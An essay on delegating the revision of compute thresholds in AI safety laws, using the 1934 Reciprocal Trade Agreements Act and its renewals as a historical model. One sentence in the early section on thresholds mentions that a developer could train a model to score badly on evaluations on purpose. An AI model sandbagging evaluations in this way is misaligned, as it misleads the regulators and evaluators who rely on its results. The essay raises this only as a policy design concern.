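# The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 as a model for delegating AI safety rules

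## Why a number written into an AI law goes out of date

In the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 (the 1934 Act), the United States Congress let the president change tariffs, the taxes on imported goods, within limits it had set in advance. Lawmakers who write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now have a roughly similar problem. Several of their laws depend on a single number, an amount of computation, and AI developers keep changing their methods after the law takes effect. Either the legislature keeps revisiting the number, or someone else gets the power to change it. When a legislature gives the executive or an agency power to make binding rules, lawyers call it a delegation.

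### What the number measures

To train an AI model, a developer runs a very large amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal values, usually on thousands of specialized chips. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation. A single Nvidia A100 processor running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A developer would need more than half a million of those processors running for the same week to reach 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold in American laws and bills.

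A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whatever exceeds a set value under more scrutiny. Such rules are common outside AI. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for instance, get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, set it at 10^26. Developers above the European threshold have to notify the authorities, test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, while the American order mostly required reports to the government.

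The reasons for choosing compute are mostly practical. A developer budgets for computation before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Outsiders can check the figure because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Large training runs are expensive, so a high enough threshold leaves out small companies and university laboratories without a special exemption. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, adds that developers can't easily cheat by using less compute, because they will normally end up with a weaker model.

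Testing what a model can do is a poor first test of which developers the law covers, because evaluators can only examine a model once it exists, they disagree about methods, and a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose.

Lawmakers care about harm, which compute measures only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for its risk, and that definitions built on nested proxies tend to drift from their original purpose. Some dangerous models are small. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Developers can also improve a model greatly after the main training run, by fine-tuning it on further examples or giving it tools. Heim and Koessler estimate that these gains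 can be equivalent to up to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime counts training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses while answering. In the paper's example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as an initial filter that selects models for closer review, which should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

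### Two kinds of drift

Suppose the legislature picks a sensible number anyway. It will still drift, and in two opposite ways.

Developers keep training larger models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold applied only to future models. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will apply first to the newest models of the richest firms and later to fairly routine ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this criticism of the EU's threshold. Cheaper chips speed up the process because the same budget buys more computation, so smaller firms cross the threshold, although a lower training cost does not make a model at 10^26 FLOP more dangerous. Officials end up reading reports about models they already understand. These are all reasons to raise the threshold.

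As researchers find better algorithms, model designs and training methods, developers can get the same ability out of less compute. A model with dangerous abilities that would once have been above the law's compute threshold can now fall below it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect, and this is a reason to lower the threshold.

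Both things happen together, so a threshold can be too wide and too narrow at once, which Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible". Algorithmic progress can also be a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms put a given ability within reach of more developers, including start-ups and academics, and a regulator who lowers the threshold to follow that ability will end up regulating them too. They also give a reason for raising it that has little to do with engineering. Regulators chose these numbers as a precaution, while they knew little about the models. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, or if society gets better at defending itself, regulators can raise the threshold.

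So choosing the right number requires political as well as technical judgment. Officials can't derive it from computing trends alone, because someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and which firms should bear the cost of monitoring for it.

US export controls from the 1990s show how badly a fixed number can go out of date. *Legal Considerations* recounts that they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Eventually the unit stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Power to change the number would have helped while the unit was still useful, but not after that.

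### Who changes the number

The obvious way to update the number is for the legislature to amend its own law. Elected members are then responsible for the decision, a statute is harder to attack in court than an agency's regulation, and firms can plan around it. But bills fail easily, and legislators and their staff deal with every subject, so they rarely know this one in depth. If they do nothing, the old number stays in force and both drifts continue. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticizes the California and New York AI laws on this ground, predicting that their rigid definitions and thresholds will probably not hold up well.

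An agency could instead study the question and advise the legislature, which would still vote on the rules. The same commentary suggests something close to this for federal policy: Congress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, or some other entity commission and compile reports on AI initiatives. Advice gives the legislature expertise without transferring any of its power, and if the agency publishes the advice, voters can at least see when their representatives have ignored it. But advice does not make legislation faster, because a recommendation faces the same delays and lobbying as any other bill.

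The remaining option is to let the agency change the number. Agencies can hire specialists, and they can revise a regulation more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Delegating also frees Congress from debating every technical detail, and Congress can still oversee the agency, overturn a regulation or rewrite the underlying law (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

How much faster this is depends on procedure. US agencies normally make rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final version, which usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. According to *Legal Considerations*, getting from proposal to final rule takes between several months and several years. White House review can add months more. Agencies may skip steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau waived the usual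 waiting period for a rule on AI chips in October 2023. Congress can also set a deadline, or let a rule take effect before comments are collected. Each shortcut has a drawback, though, because the comment period gives outsiders a chance to show that the agency has its facts wrong.

Critics of delegation have bigger worries than speed. Arnold and Bernardo list three common concerns: sudden changes that firms cannot plan for, officials who stretch the law far beyond what legislators intended, and agencies that lack the knowledge to do the job. Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, should be added to the list. It is a real danger because a handful of AI companies know far more about training runs than any regulator does. Legislatures are also vulnerable to industry pressure. California's lawmakers repeatedly amended SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, after opponents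 argued that it would stifle innovation, and the governor vetoed it anyway. But a fight over a bill tends to draw more public attention than a technical revision to a rule.

An agency may also leave the number unchanged. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, supports giving the Commerce Department more power over AI safety rules but doubts that it would prioritize the work, given Secretary Howard Lutnick's general skepticism about the risks. A fixed timetable may help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a study which found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

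Much of the case against delegation is a case against open-ended delegation. Arnold and Bernardo suggest regular reviews, limits on the range of permitted changes, and a clause stating the law's purpose. A legislature can also add a sunset, a date on which the power ends unless the legislature renews it. A bounded delegation states how far, for how long and by what procedure an agency may change a rule. Congress already makes grants with some of these features. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which sets yearly volume targets for renewable fuel within strict limits set by a 2007 statute.

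Tight bounds that let an agency change only the number would stop it from switching to a different measure if training compute were no longer a good indicator of danger, as happened to the measure in the supercomputer rules. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want ways to replace the measure as well as the value. But a wider grant of power lets an unelected official decide more about whom the law covers, and is more exposed to constitutional challenge.

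A legislature could replace the fixed number with a formula, which no official would have to update. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that always stays, say, a factor of ten below the largest training run to date. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. But to find out whether the law applied, a developer would need to know the size of a rival's training run under the first formula, or guess how a 2024 model would have performed under the second. A formula also commits the law to one view of whether the threshold should rise or fall, and Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override it.

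### The threshold and the duties

A threshold determines which firms a law covers. What those firms must do is a separate decision, and a legislature can delegate either one without the other.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Bullock reviewed in July 2026, delegates considerable power over AI developers' duties. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and handle catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of these documents. Bullock supports this power by pointing to state laws that lack it. California's law lets a company comply with a thin, general document, as Bullock says xAI has done. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. Liccardo, a member of Congress, proposes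 a different kind of delegation, in which CAISI would define the industry's best safety practices and companies that met them would gain protection from liability under state law.

Legal duties, such as audit requirements, are much harder to bound than thresholds. A legislature can limit a number with another number, for example by forbidding the agency to raise or lower it by more than a set factor. It can't do this for an audit requirement, because half an audit requirement has no clear meaning. It has to limit the agency's power over duties in words, such as a list of permitted subjects or a statement of purpose, and lawyers can argue over those words for years. A tariff rate is a number, like a threshold, but it works more like a duty because it fixes how much an importer pays.

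### The 1934 Act as an older answer

Congress had trouble keeping tariff rates up to date in the 1930s. On March 2, 1934, after Secretary of State Cordell Hull had pressed for a new trade policy, Roosevelt used his *Speech to Congress on Foreign Trade* (1934) to ask for the power to change them. The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the Tariff Act of 1930* (1934), was approved on June 12. It let the president raise or lower existing rates by up to half through agreements with other countries, without a new vote on each change. The power to make those agreements lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. No AI bill or published paper appears to name the 1934 Act as a template. The closest link in legal writing on AI is to an older tariff dispute, the 1928 Supreme Court case *J.W. Hampton*. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the case as authority for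 delegation, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists it among its references.

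## What the 1934 Act let the president do

### How Congress had set tariffs

Before 1934 Congress set tariffs itself, product by product. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 had a schedule for chemicals, oils and paints, with separate entries for products such as borax, camphor, chalk and chloroform. Interest groups lobbied over these entries and members of Congress looked after the industries they represented, according to *Trade and the Separation of Powers*, an article in the California Law Review.

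By the end of the 1920s the tariff had about 3,300 rates. President Hoover asked Congress to revise only the duties on farm goods and on the products of industries in a slump. In the Tariff Act of 1930, known as Smoot-Hawley, Congress changed 1,122 rates and raised 887 of them, as Time's *The Tariff Passed at Last* reported. The Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill, *The Tariff Act of 1929*, shows how detailed the work was. For chemicals alone, the committee received requests to change rates in 50 of the schedule's 98 paragraphs. It lowered 56 rates and raised 18, and 19 of the cuts removed the duty altogether.

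Congress took more than a year to pass the Tariff Act of 1930. Hull testified that hearings began in the spring of 1929 and that the act became law on June 17, 1930. He said the previous general tariff had taken from December 1920 to September 1922. His testimony appears in *Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (1934), the Senate Finance Committee's record of its hearings on the 1934 bill.

Over the two years after the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, US imports and exports each fell by about 40 percent in volume. The Depression was shrinking trade anyway, but several foreign governments retaliated with their own tariffs, and many politicians blamed Smoot-Hawley. The 1934 Act amended Smoot-Hawley without repealing its rates, so those rates mostly became the starting point for bargaining.

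### The flexible tariff and earlier bargaining

Congress had already tried letting the president adjust rates. The "flexible tariff" provision of the Fordney-McCumber Tariff of 1922 let him raise or lower a duty by up to 50 percent to make up for the difference between American and foreign production costs. If a product cost $10 to make in the United States and $7 abroad, the duty was supposed to be about $3. The Tariff Commission, a federal body that studied trade, investigated the costs and held a hearing, and the president then decided whether to proclaim the new rate. Basing rates on a calculation was supposed to keep politics out of the process. Congress kept this power in section 336 of the 1930 Act.

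*Trade and the Separation of Powers* notes that the economists who had to do the calculations thought the exercise was futile, because costs were hard to estimate and every estimate involved judgment calls about the market. Hull told the Senate committee that in many cases it was impossible to find anything resembling a cost of production. The process was also slow. Hull recalled that it had dealt with about 15 items in the six years of the Coolidge administration.

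When presidents used the power, they often raised duties. In an early count, Time listed seven Tariff Commission reports to Coolidge, five of which recommended increases that he promptly put into effect. The duty on wheat went from 30 to 42 cents a bushel. Three of the five duties rose by exactly 50 percent, the legal maximum (barium dioxide went from 4 cents to 6), which suggests that the limit determined the final figure more than the cost calculation did. The formula also did not include what other countries charged on American goods, so the president could not use it to offer a lower duty in exchange for a lower one abroad.

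Presidents already had some narrow powers to bargain over tariffs. The United States Tariff Commission's official history, *Operation of the Trade Agreements Program* (1949), describes two from the Tariff Act of 1897. Section 3 let the president make small cuts on a short list of goods, including wine, spirits and paintings, without going back to the Senate, and it led to agreements with nine countries. Section 4 allowed cuts of up to 20 percent on any product, but only if the Senate ratified the agreement and Congress approved it. Presidents negotiated agreements with seven countries under section 4, and the Senate ratified none of them. Supporters of the 1934 bill took this as evidence that an agreement needing a later vote was hardly worth negotiating.

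### The clauses of the Act

The 1934 Act filled about three pages of the statute book. Its stated purpose was to expand foreign markets for American products to help with "the present emergency" of unemployment and depression. The purpose clause restricted the president slightly. Consumer groups had supported the bill, but Congress did not list savings for consumers among the Act's aims, and the United States Tariff Commission concluded that a president who cut a duty only to make goods cheaper would exceed his authority.

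Before acting, the president had to find "as a fact" that existing duties or other import restrictions, American or foreign, were "unduly burdening and restricting" US trade. He also had to find that an agreement would serve the Act's purpose. The House bill had required only one of these findings and did not contain the words "as a fact". The Senate Finance Committee added those words and required both findings. Its report on the bill, *Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (1934), explains that Congress was setting a policy and the president would carry it out only when the facts called for it.

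The finding was still easy to make. The Act gave no measure of an undue burden and did not require a hearing on the question. By 1933 the value of American exports had fallen to about a third of its 1929 level, so a president would have had little trouble describing almost any trade barrier as a burden.

The president could then make an agreement with a foreign government and proclaim whatever changes in import restrictions were "required or appropriate to carry out" that agreement. Without an agreement, he could not change any rate under this Act. He could also promise not to change existing treatment, for example by keeping a product on the free list, which covered goods that entered without duty. The House Ways and Means Committee wanted agreements to cover excise taxes too, because exporters had seen foreign governments cut a tariff and then cancel the benefit with an excise tax on the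 same goods. In return, the president could promise not to raise American excise taxes on imports, but he had no power to change them.

The next clause barred any proclamation from increasing or decreasing "by more than 50 per centum any existing rate of duty". The president therefore could not abolish a duty, only change it within that limit. The duty on butter, which was 14 cents a pound, could go no lower than 7 cents and no higher than 21.

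The phrase "existing rate" was ambiguous. If the president cut a duty from 60 percent to 30 in one agreement, he could arguably have treated 30 percent as the existing rate and cut it to 15 in the next. The United States Tariff Commission called the language vague but thought it was obviously intended to prevent several agreements together from taking a duty below half of the rate already fixed by law.

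The purpose of the power to raise duties is less clear. Hull told the committee that the United States might threaten to raise a rate by 50 percent unless another country lowered its own. But the president could proclaim a new rate only to carry out an agreement, and a foreign government was unlikely to sign an agreement that raised duties on its own exports. To make a real threat, he would have needed section 338 of the 1930 Act, which let him put extra duties on goods from countries that discriminated against American trade.

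Congress also forbade the president to move any product between the free list and the dutiable list. This added little for dutiable goods, because he could not cut a duty by more than half and so could not remove it anyway. The ban mattered more for goods on the free list, which had no existing rate to which the percentage limit could apply. Without the ban, a president might have argued that he could tax them at any rate.

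Congress set the range within which the president could change tariffs, and the administration negotiated with foreign governments inside that range. Even if a country offered to abolish every duty on American cars, the United States could do no more than halve its duty on any product in return. American officials raised these limits in the first conversations, and the talks ended if the other government could not negotiate within them.

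The Act constrained the president with a 50 percent limit on tariff changes, a notice requirement and a three-year sunset, but Congress gave him almost no guidance on how to choose within the permitted range. The Act did not specify whether a 60 percent duty should become 55 or 30, or whether he should cut the duty on lace or the one on clocks. *Trade and the Separation of Powers* is right about this lack of guidance, but it goes too far in calling the delegation "remarkably unconstrained" and treating the sunset as the only significant constraint, because it leaves out the other two limits.

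The new rates generally applied to the same product from every country, including countries that had given nothing in return. Trade lawyers call this unconditional most-favored-nation treatment. Cuba was an exception, because the United States had long charged lower duties on Cuban goods, but the 50 percent limit applied there too. The president could suspend the new rates for a country that discriminated against American trade, or whose policies "in his opinion" tended to defeat the Act's purposes. The United States withheld the new rates from Germany and, for a short time, from Australia.

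Equal treatment made bargaining harder, because any tariff cut also went to third countries that had offered nothing in return. American negotiators therefore offered a cut mainly to the country that was, or would probably become, a main supplier of the product. Other suppliers then gained less without making concessions of their own, and the United States could still offer them cuts on the products they sold most.

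The president's power to make agreements lasted three years, until June 12, 1937. The House had added this sunset in a form that would have ended the whole Act. The Senate Finance Committee narrowed it, because ending the Act would also have ended the equal-treatment rule while agreements were still running. The sunset therefore stopped new agreements but left existing ones in place. Each agreement had to let either government leave after three years at most, and after that on no more than six months' notice. If neither left, the agreement continued, so one signed in the last week of the president's authority could outlast that authority by many years. The president could also end a proclamation at any time, in whole or in part.

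The final section required "reasonable public notice" before the government concluded an agreement, so that anyone interested could give their views to the president or an agency he chose. The president also had to seek advice from the Tariff Commission and the Departments of State, Agriculture and Commerce. He did not have to follow their advice, or to answer the public's objections the way agencies must under modern notice and comment. The House bill required neither public notice nor consultation with these bodies, and Hull had argued against making notice and hearings compulsory.

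### The debate in 1934

According to an editor's introduction to Roosevelt's March message, he had moved slowly on trade because he feared that cheap imports would hold back the recovery. When he asked for the power, he said he would use it "within carefully guarded limits" and without injuring any important American interest. His main argument was that other governments were dividing up world trade through negotiated agreements, and that a country that could not change its terms quickly had little to offer them.

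The House majority counted 68 trade agreements made among other countries since January 1933. It found that in most countries with such agreements, the executive decided which duties to cut and parliament's approval was nearly a formality. The majority also pointed to industries that depended on exports. American farmers normally sold more than half of their cotton and about 40 percent of their tobacco abroad.

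The Republican minority on the House committee disputed the economics, because it thought the Depression had caused the collapse in trade and not the other way round. It pointed out that exports in 1929 had been only a tenth of the value of the country's output of movable goods and a seventeenth of national income. More imports, it argued, might therefore do more damage to domestic industries than extra exports could repair. In the Senate, Frederic Walcott of Connecticut worried about New England's clock and hardware makers, who paid wages several times those of their foreign competitors. He pointed out that a president could, even without meaning to, ruin one region's industries for the benefit of another region.

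Neither side could test its predictions against a real proposal. When Senator Daniel Hastings of Delaware asked Hull for one example of a deal that might help the country, Hull refused, saying it would be presumptuous to plan negotiations before Congress had passed the bill. His refusal was reasonable for a negotiator, but it meant that Congress voted on a range of tariff changes without knowing which rates would change.

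Much of the Senate hearing was about taxing power. David Reed, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained that the flexible tariff came with a guiding rule and a hearing, while the new bill left the choice to the president. He reminded Hull that in 1929, as a member of the House, Hull had called the flexible tariff "too much power for a bad man to have" and more than a good man should want. Hull replied that he had been speaking of normal times. Reed also read from a 1929 radio address in which Senator Alben Barkley, a Kentucky Democrat, had denied that Congress could give the president power to tax the people. Barkley said he would make the same speech again about the flexible tariff, but that the new bill mainly regulated foreign commerce. The distinction mattered somewhat in law, although an importer would pay the same duty either way.

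The critics were inconsistent too. Senator Edward Costigan of Colorado pointed out that some of Hull's questioners had voted for section 338, which let the president impose new duties without a public hearing. Both parties seem to have accepted delegation more readily when they expected to like the results. Reed also suggested that the sunset was meant to keep the power from a Republican successor. But the next presidential term began in January 1937 and the power ran until June, so a successor would have held it for a few months.

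Hull's testimony to the Senate Finance Committee on April 26 was weakest on secrecy. Reed asked how dairy farmers would know that the government was discussing butter duties with Denmark. Hull answered that they had "some very alert representatives" in Washington. Reed said that every industry would need "a sort of detective" to watch the State Department. When senators pressed Hull to accept a right to notice and a hearing, he said that the government would need two or three new Commerce Department buildings to hear everyone, and that long hearings would defeat the purpose of an emergency law. Six days later, the committee reported the bill with the notice section added, to protect producers who feared hasty action without a chance to present their views.

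Opponents also called the bill unconstitutional. The House minority argued that the agreements would really be treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The majority replied that the bill went no further than earlier laws, starting with a 1794 act that let the president stop ships from leaving port. It added that the Supreme Court had upheld tariff delegations in 1892 and 1928. Historians have not generally seen the Act as so ordinary. Irwin (2017), in *The New Deal and Reciprocal Trade Agreements, 1932-1943*, calls it "an unprecedented grant of power". Most of its parts had precedents, but the earlier laws had tied the president to a cost formula, a short list of goods or a later vote in Congress, and the 1934 Act dropped all of these limits at once.

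The House passed the bill on March 29 by 274 votes to 111, and the Senate passed it on June 4 by 57 to 33. The House vote divided almost entirely along party lines. Only two Republicans voted in favor, according to Time, and some protectionist Republicans said the bill would create a "fascist dictatorship in respect to tariffs".

Several senators tried to narrow the bill on the last day. Hiram Johnson, a California Republican, proposed that each agreement should need a majority vote in both houses, held within 20 days, before it could take effect. The Senate rejected this 50 to 34, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Johnson's requirement would have been much easier to meet than the Senate ratification that had stopped the agreements under the 1897 Act, but it would still have let Congress block a deal after the other government had signed it.

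Hastings tried to close the gap in the sunset provision with an amendment that would have made every agreement open to termination within six months of the end of the three-year period. It lost 54 to 26, by Voteview's count. Huey Long, a Louisiana Democrat, proposed barring the president from cutting farm duties below the level that equalized production costs, which was the old flexible-tariff test. His proposal came much closer to passing, losing 46 to 40 according to Voteview.

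### One agreement, from notice to proclamation

Roosevelt set out the procedure in an executive order on June 27, 1934. The Secretary of State had to announce each negotiation at least 30 days before concluding an agreement. The first agreement, with Cuba, was ready by August 24, ten weeks after the Act became law. But it gave special treatment to Cuban goods, so the agreement with Sweden, signed on May 25, 1935, is a better guide to the normal process. The United States Tariff Commission describes the stages such agreements usually went through.

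Talks began through ordinary diplomatic channels, where officials established whether the other government could accept the Act's limits and the equal-treatment rule. The main American body was the Trade Agreements Committee, which had a State Department chairman and members from the agencies named in the Act and several others. It appointed a smaller committee for each country. Each smaller committee got export figures from the Commerce Department and import figures from the Tariff Commission, and drew up separate lists of concessions to request and concessions to consider granting. The main committee decided by simple majority, with one vote per agency. Outvoted members could send a minority report to the Secretary of State, or even to the president.

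If the Secretary and the president approved, the two governments agreed on which goods to discuss, and the Secretary published the notice. Companies could then send written arguments to a second body, the Committee for Reciprocity Information, or speak at its public hearings. This committee summarized what it received and passed everything to the Trade Agreements Committee, but did not decide any rates. The two committees had mostly the same members, so objections were likely to reach the people drafting the offers, but no independent body judged whether the objections were right.

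The country committee revised its lists in light of the hearings, the Trade Agreements Committee reviewed them, and the president approved the final versions. The State Department led the negotiations, but its negotiators had to follow the committee's instructions. If Sweden wanted a deeper cut than the list allowed, the negotiators had to take the request back to the committee. After the signing, the president proclaimed the new rates and published the full agreement. The cuts usually took effect at least 30 days after the proclamation. Sweden's agreement came into force on August 5, 1935, ten weeks after the signing, without any vote in Congress.

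By the end of the first three years, the administration had made 16 agreements with 17 countries. The most far-reaching was probably the 1936 agreement with Canada. Officials also held public hearings on agreements with Spain and Italy and got fairly far in the talks, but could not conclude either.

The public notice was less complete than Reed wanted. Until 1937 it came with a list of only the principal imports from the other country, and negotiators sometimes cut duties on minor products left off the list. A small manufacturer could read the notice, decide that its product was safe, and then find that the duty on it had been cut. From 1937 the government listed every product on which it would consider a concession. In 1947 it also began publishing the Tariff Commission's evidence on those products before negotiations.

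## Renewals from 1937 to 1962, and why tariffs fell

### The renewals

The president's power to make trade agreements was due to expire on June 12, 1937. Congress renewed it that March, the first of eleven renewals before the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 replaced it with a new grant of power. The dates below come from the notes to the U.S. Code section *Equalization of costs of production*, the changes in wording mostly from the section *Foreign trade agreements*, and the 1962 terms from the section *Basic authority for trade agreements*.

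| Signed | Power ran until | Delay after the old term ended | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 1937 | June 12, 1940 | none | none |
| April 12, 1940 | June 12, 1943 | none | none |
| June 7, 1943 | June 12, 1945 | none | shorter term |
| July 5, 1945 | June 12, 1948 | 23 days | cuts of up to half from January 1945 rates |
| June 26, 1948 | June 30, 1949 | 14 days | peril point |
| September 26, 1949 | June 12, 1951 | 88 days | repeal of the 1948 act and its peril point |
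| June 16, 1951 | June 12, 1953 | 4 days | peril point again; escape-clause investigations |
| August 7, 1953 | June 12, 1954 | 56 days | one-year term |
| July 1, 1954 | June 12, 1955 | 19 days | one-year term |
| June 21, 1955 | June 30, 1958 | 9 days | further cuts of up to 15 percent |
| August 20, 1958 | June 30, 1962 | 51 days | further cuts; higher ceiling on increases |
| October 11, 1962 | June 30, 1967 | 103 days | cuts of up to half from July 1962 rates |

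Congress renewed the power on time until 1943 and was late every time after that. It counted each new term from an earlier expiry date, so the power looks almost continuous on paper, but in August 1949 the president had no authority to sign a new agreement. The delays probably did little harm, because existing agreements stayed in force when the power lapsed.

The 1949 renewal extended the president's power to make trade agreements for three years from June 12, 1948, which left less than 21 months from the day Truman signed it. Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, lists it as a two-year extension, while Irwin (1998), in *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements*, calls it a retroactive three-year one.

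The early renewals left the Act's text almost unchanged. Republicans had promised in their 1936 platform to repeal the Act, and in 1937 House Republicans voted 87 to 3 against renewing it, but the Democrats had a huge majority. The United States Tariff Commission noted that both sides mostly repeated their arguments from 1934. Severe droughts in 1934 and 1936 had disrupted farm trade, which made it even harder to tell what the agreements had done. When the three-year limit set by Congress ran out, there was still no clear evidence to judge the program by.

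By 1940 Europe was at war, and some members of Congress doubted that a program to promote exports was still useful. Hull answered that other countries would treat even a temporary lapse as permanent abandonment, and that the United States needed to preserve the program's principles for after the war. Opponents complained that the administration had stretched its power. Its negotiators had reduced the special import taxes imposed by the revenue acts of 1932 and 1934, taxes that courts had classed as duties. They had also promised other governments not to impose quotas on some goods. House Republicans voted 146 to 5 against renewal.

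In 1943 a majority of House Republicans voted for renewal for the first time, in a show of wartime unity. Congress rejected a proposal that would have let it revoke agreements by joint resolution. It made one minor amendment, which added the operations of international cartels to the grounds on which the president could withhold the new rates from a country. The president had few chances to negotiate agreements during the war. One with Canada covered only silver fox furs, and Iceland was the only new partner between 1943 and 1945.

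### The 1945 grant and what came after it

By 1945 negotiators had used much of the authority Congress had given them to cut tariffs. They had made the full 50 percent cut on over 40 percent of dutiable imports, and smaller cuts on more than 20 percent. Roosevelt asked for power to halve tariffs again. Congress agreed, and replaced the ambiguous phrase "existing rate" with the rate in force on January 1, 1945.

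A 60 percent duty that an agreement had lowered to 30 could now fall to 15, while one that negotiators had never touched could still fall only to 30. The amendment therefore let the president cut duties further than before only on products whose duties he had already cut. House Democrats supported it by 205 to 12, and House Republicans opposed it by 140 to 33. House leaders helped defeat a dozen proposed changes, some of which would have given Congress a veto or favored particular industries.

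The next five renewals gave the president no further room to cut tariffs. In 1949 a Democratic Congress deleted the 1934 Act's references to the Depression, which the notes to the U.S. Code describe as obsolete. The emergency that had justified the power was over, but by then few members wanted to end the power. Republicans controlled Congress in 1953, and Eisenhower got his one-year renewal only after pledging not to pursue new trade agreements. Each renewal from 1951 to 1958 included a statement that Congress was neither approving nor disapproving the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the agreement among many countries that American negotiators had helped create under the same power in 1947.

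In 1955 Congress let the president either cut January 1955 rates by a total of 15 percent, in yearly steps of no more than 5, or lower duties above 50 percent of a product's value to 50 percent. The 1955 act also required regular reports to Congress. The 1958 act ran for four years and allowed further cuts from that year's rates. The 1962 act allowed five years of agreements and cuts of up to half from the rates of July 1, 1962. Under it, the president only had to determine that trade restrictions were an undue burden, rather than find it "as a fact" as the 1934 act had required. A national-security provision introduced in the 1954 act became section 232 of the 1962 act.

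Each grant of authority set a firm limit on tariff cuts, but the cuts compounded over successive grants. If negotiators made the largest cut allowed every time, a 60 percent duty could fall to 30 percent under the 1934 Act, 15 percent under the 1945 act, 12.75 percent under the 1955 act and about 6.4 percent under the 1962 act, even without any cut under the 1958 act. The total cut would be nearly nine-tenths, which Congress never authorized in a single vote.

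For increases, however, Congress began in 1958 to measure the 50 percent limit from the rates of July 1, 1934, and the 1962 act did the same. A president could therefore have agreed to raise that 6.4 percent duty to 90 percent, which was 50 percent above its 1934 rate.

### The peril point and the escape clause

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1946, shortly before the GATT talks in Geneva. Early in 1947 Thomas Jenkins, an Ohio Republican, proposed a resolution to halt the talks until the Tariff Commission had studied what lower tariffs would do to American industry. Two senior Republican senators agreed with the State Department to stop the resolution if every future agreement contained an escape clause, a provision for withdrawing a tariff cut that was injuring a domestic industry. Truman ordered the clause included on February 25. The 1942 agreement with Mexico already had one,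 and the administration had promised more of them during the 1945 debate.

The clause applied only if both "unforeseen developments" and the tariff cut had increased imports of a product so much that they caused or threatened serious injury to domestic producers. The government could then withdraw or modify the cut, for example by adding a quota. Irwin reports that it received 21 applications between 1947 and 1951, and that most failed at the preliminary investigation. Only two led to higher tariffs, one on women's fur felt hats and hat bodies and the other on hatters' fur. The 1951 renewal strengthened the procedure by requiring the Tariff Commission to investigate complaints of injury from trade agreements.

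Before an agreement, the Tariff Commission determined the peril point, the lowest tariff rate it judged a domestic industry could bear without serious injury. If the commission put the peril point for a 40 percent duty at 30 percent, the president could agree to 30 percent without further explanation. He could also agree to 25 percent, but had to explain that decision to Congress. Hiscox overstates the rule by describing it as a prohibition on cuts below the peril point.

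In 1948 the Republican Congress renewed the president's power for only one year and introduced the peril point. House Republicans, who had opposed most earlier renewals, voted 218 to 5 for this one, and Democrats voted 142 to 16 against it. A Democratic Congress repealed the peril point in 1949, and another restored it in 1951 against the wishes of a Democratic president. The escape clause remained throughout because the GATT contained one.

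Tariff cutting nearly stopped after the 1947 Geneva round. Later rounds of GATT talks at Annecy in 1949, Torquay in 1950–51 and Geneva in 1955–56 reduced American tariffs by only about 2.5 percent each, on average. Protectionist feeling was growing, partly because European countries were slow to stop discriminating against American goods. The negotiators also had little authority left to cut duties. A duty that they had halved in 1947 could not fall further until Congress moved the baseline in 1955. Congress could therefore slow the program without repealing it, by not renewing the authority to cut. The peril point does not seem to explain the slowdown, because the Torquay talks took place while it was not in force and achieved no more than the others.

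### How far tariffs fell

By 1946 the United States had signed agreements with 27 countries, according to *Reversing Protectionism* (Buzard, Jestrab and Xiong, 2024). The researchers digitized American tariff schedules from 1930 to 1947 and matched them to import records for about 5,300 products. The agreements changed the duties on nearly 2,000 products, about half of those subject to a duty in 1930. The agreement with Britain covered 890 products and the one with El Salvador covered 8. At Geneva in 1947 the United States made commitments on 2,037 products, about half of them for the first time.

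The usual measure of the average tariff is the revenue from duties divided by the value of the imports subject to duty. It was 59 percent in 1932, 46.7 percent in 1934, 37.3 percent in 1939, 13.9 percent in 1948 and about 12 percent in 1954.

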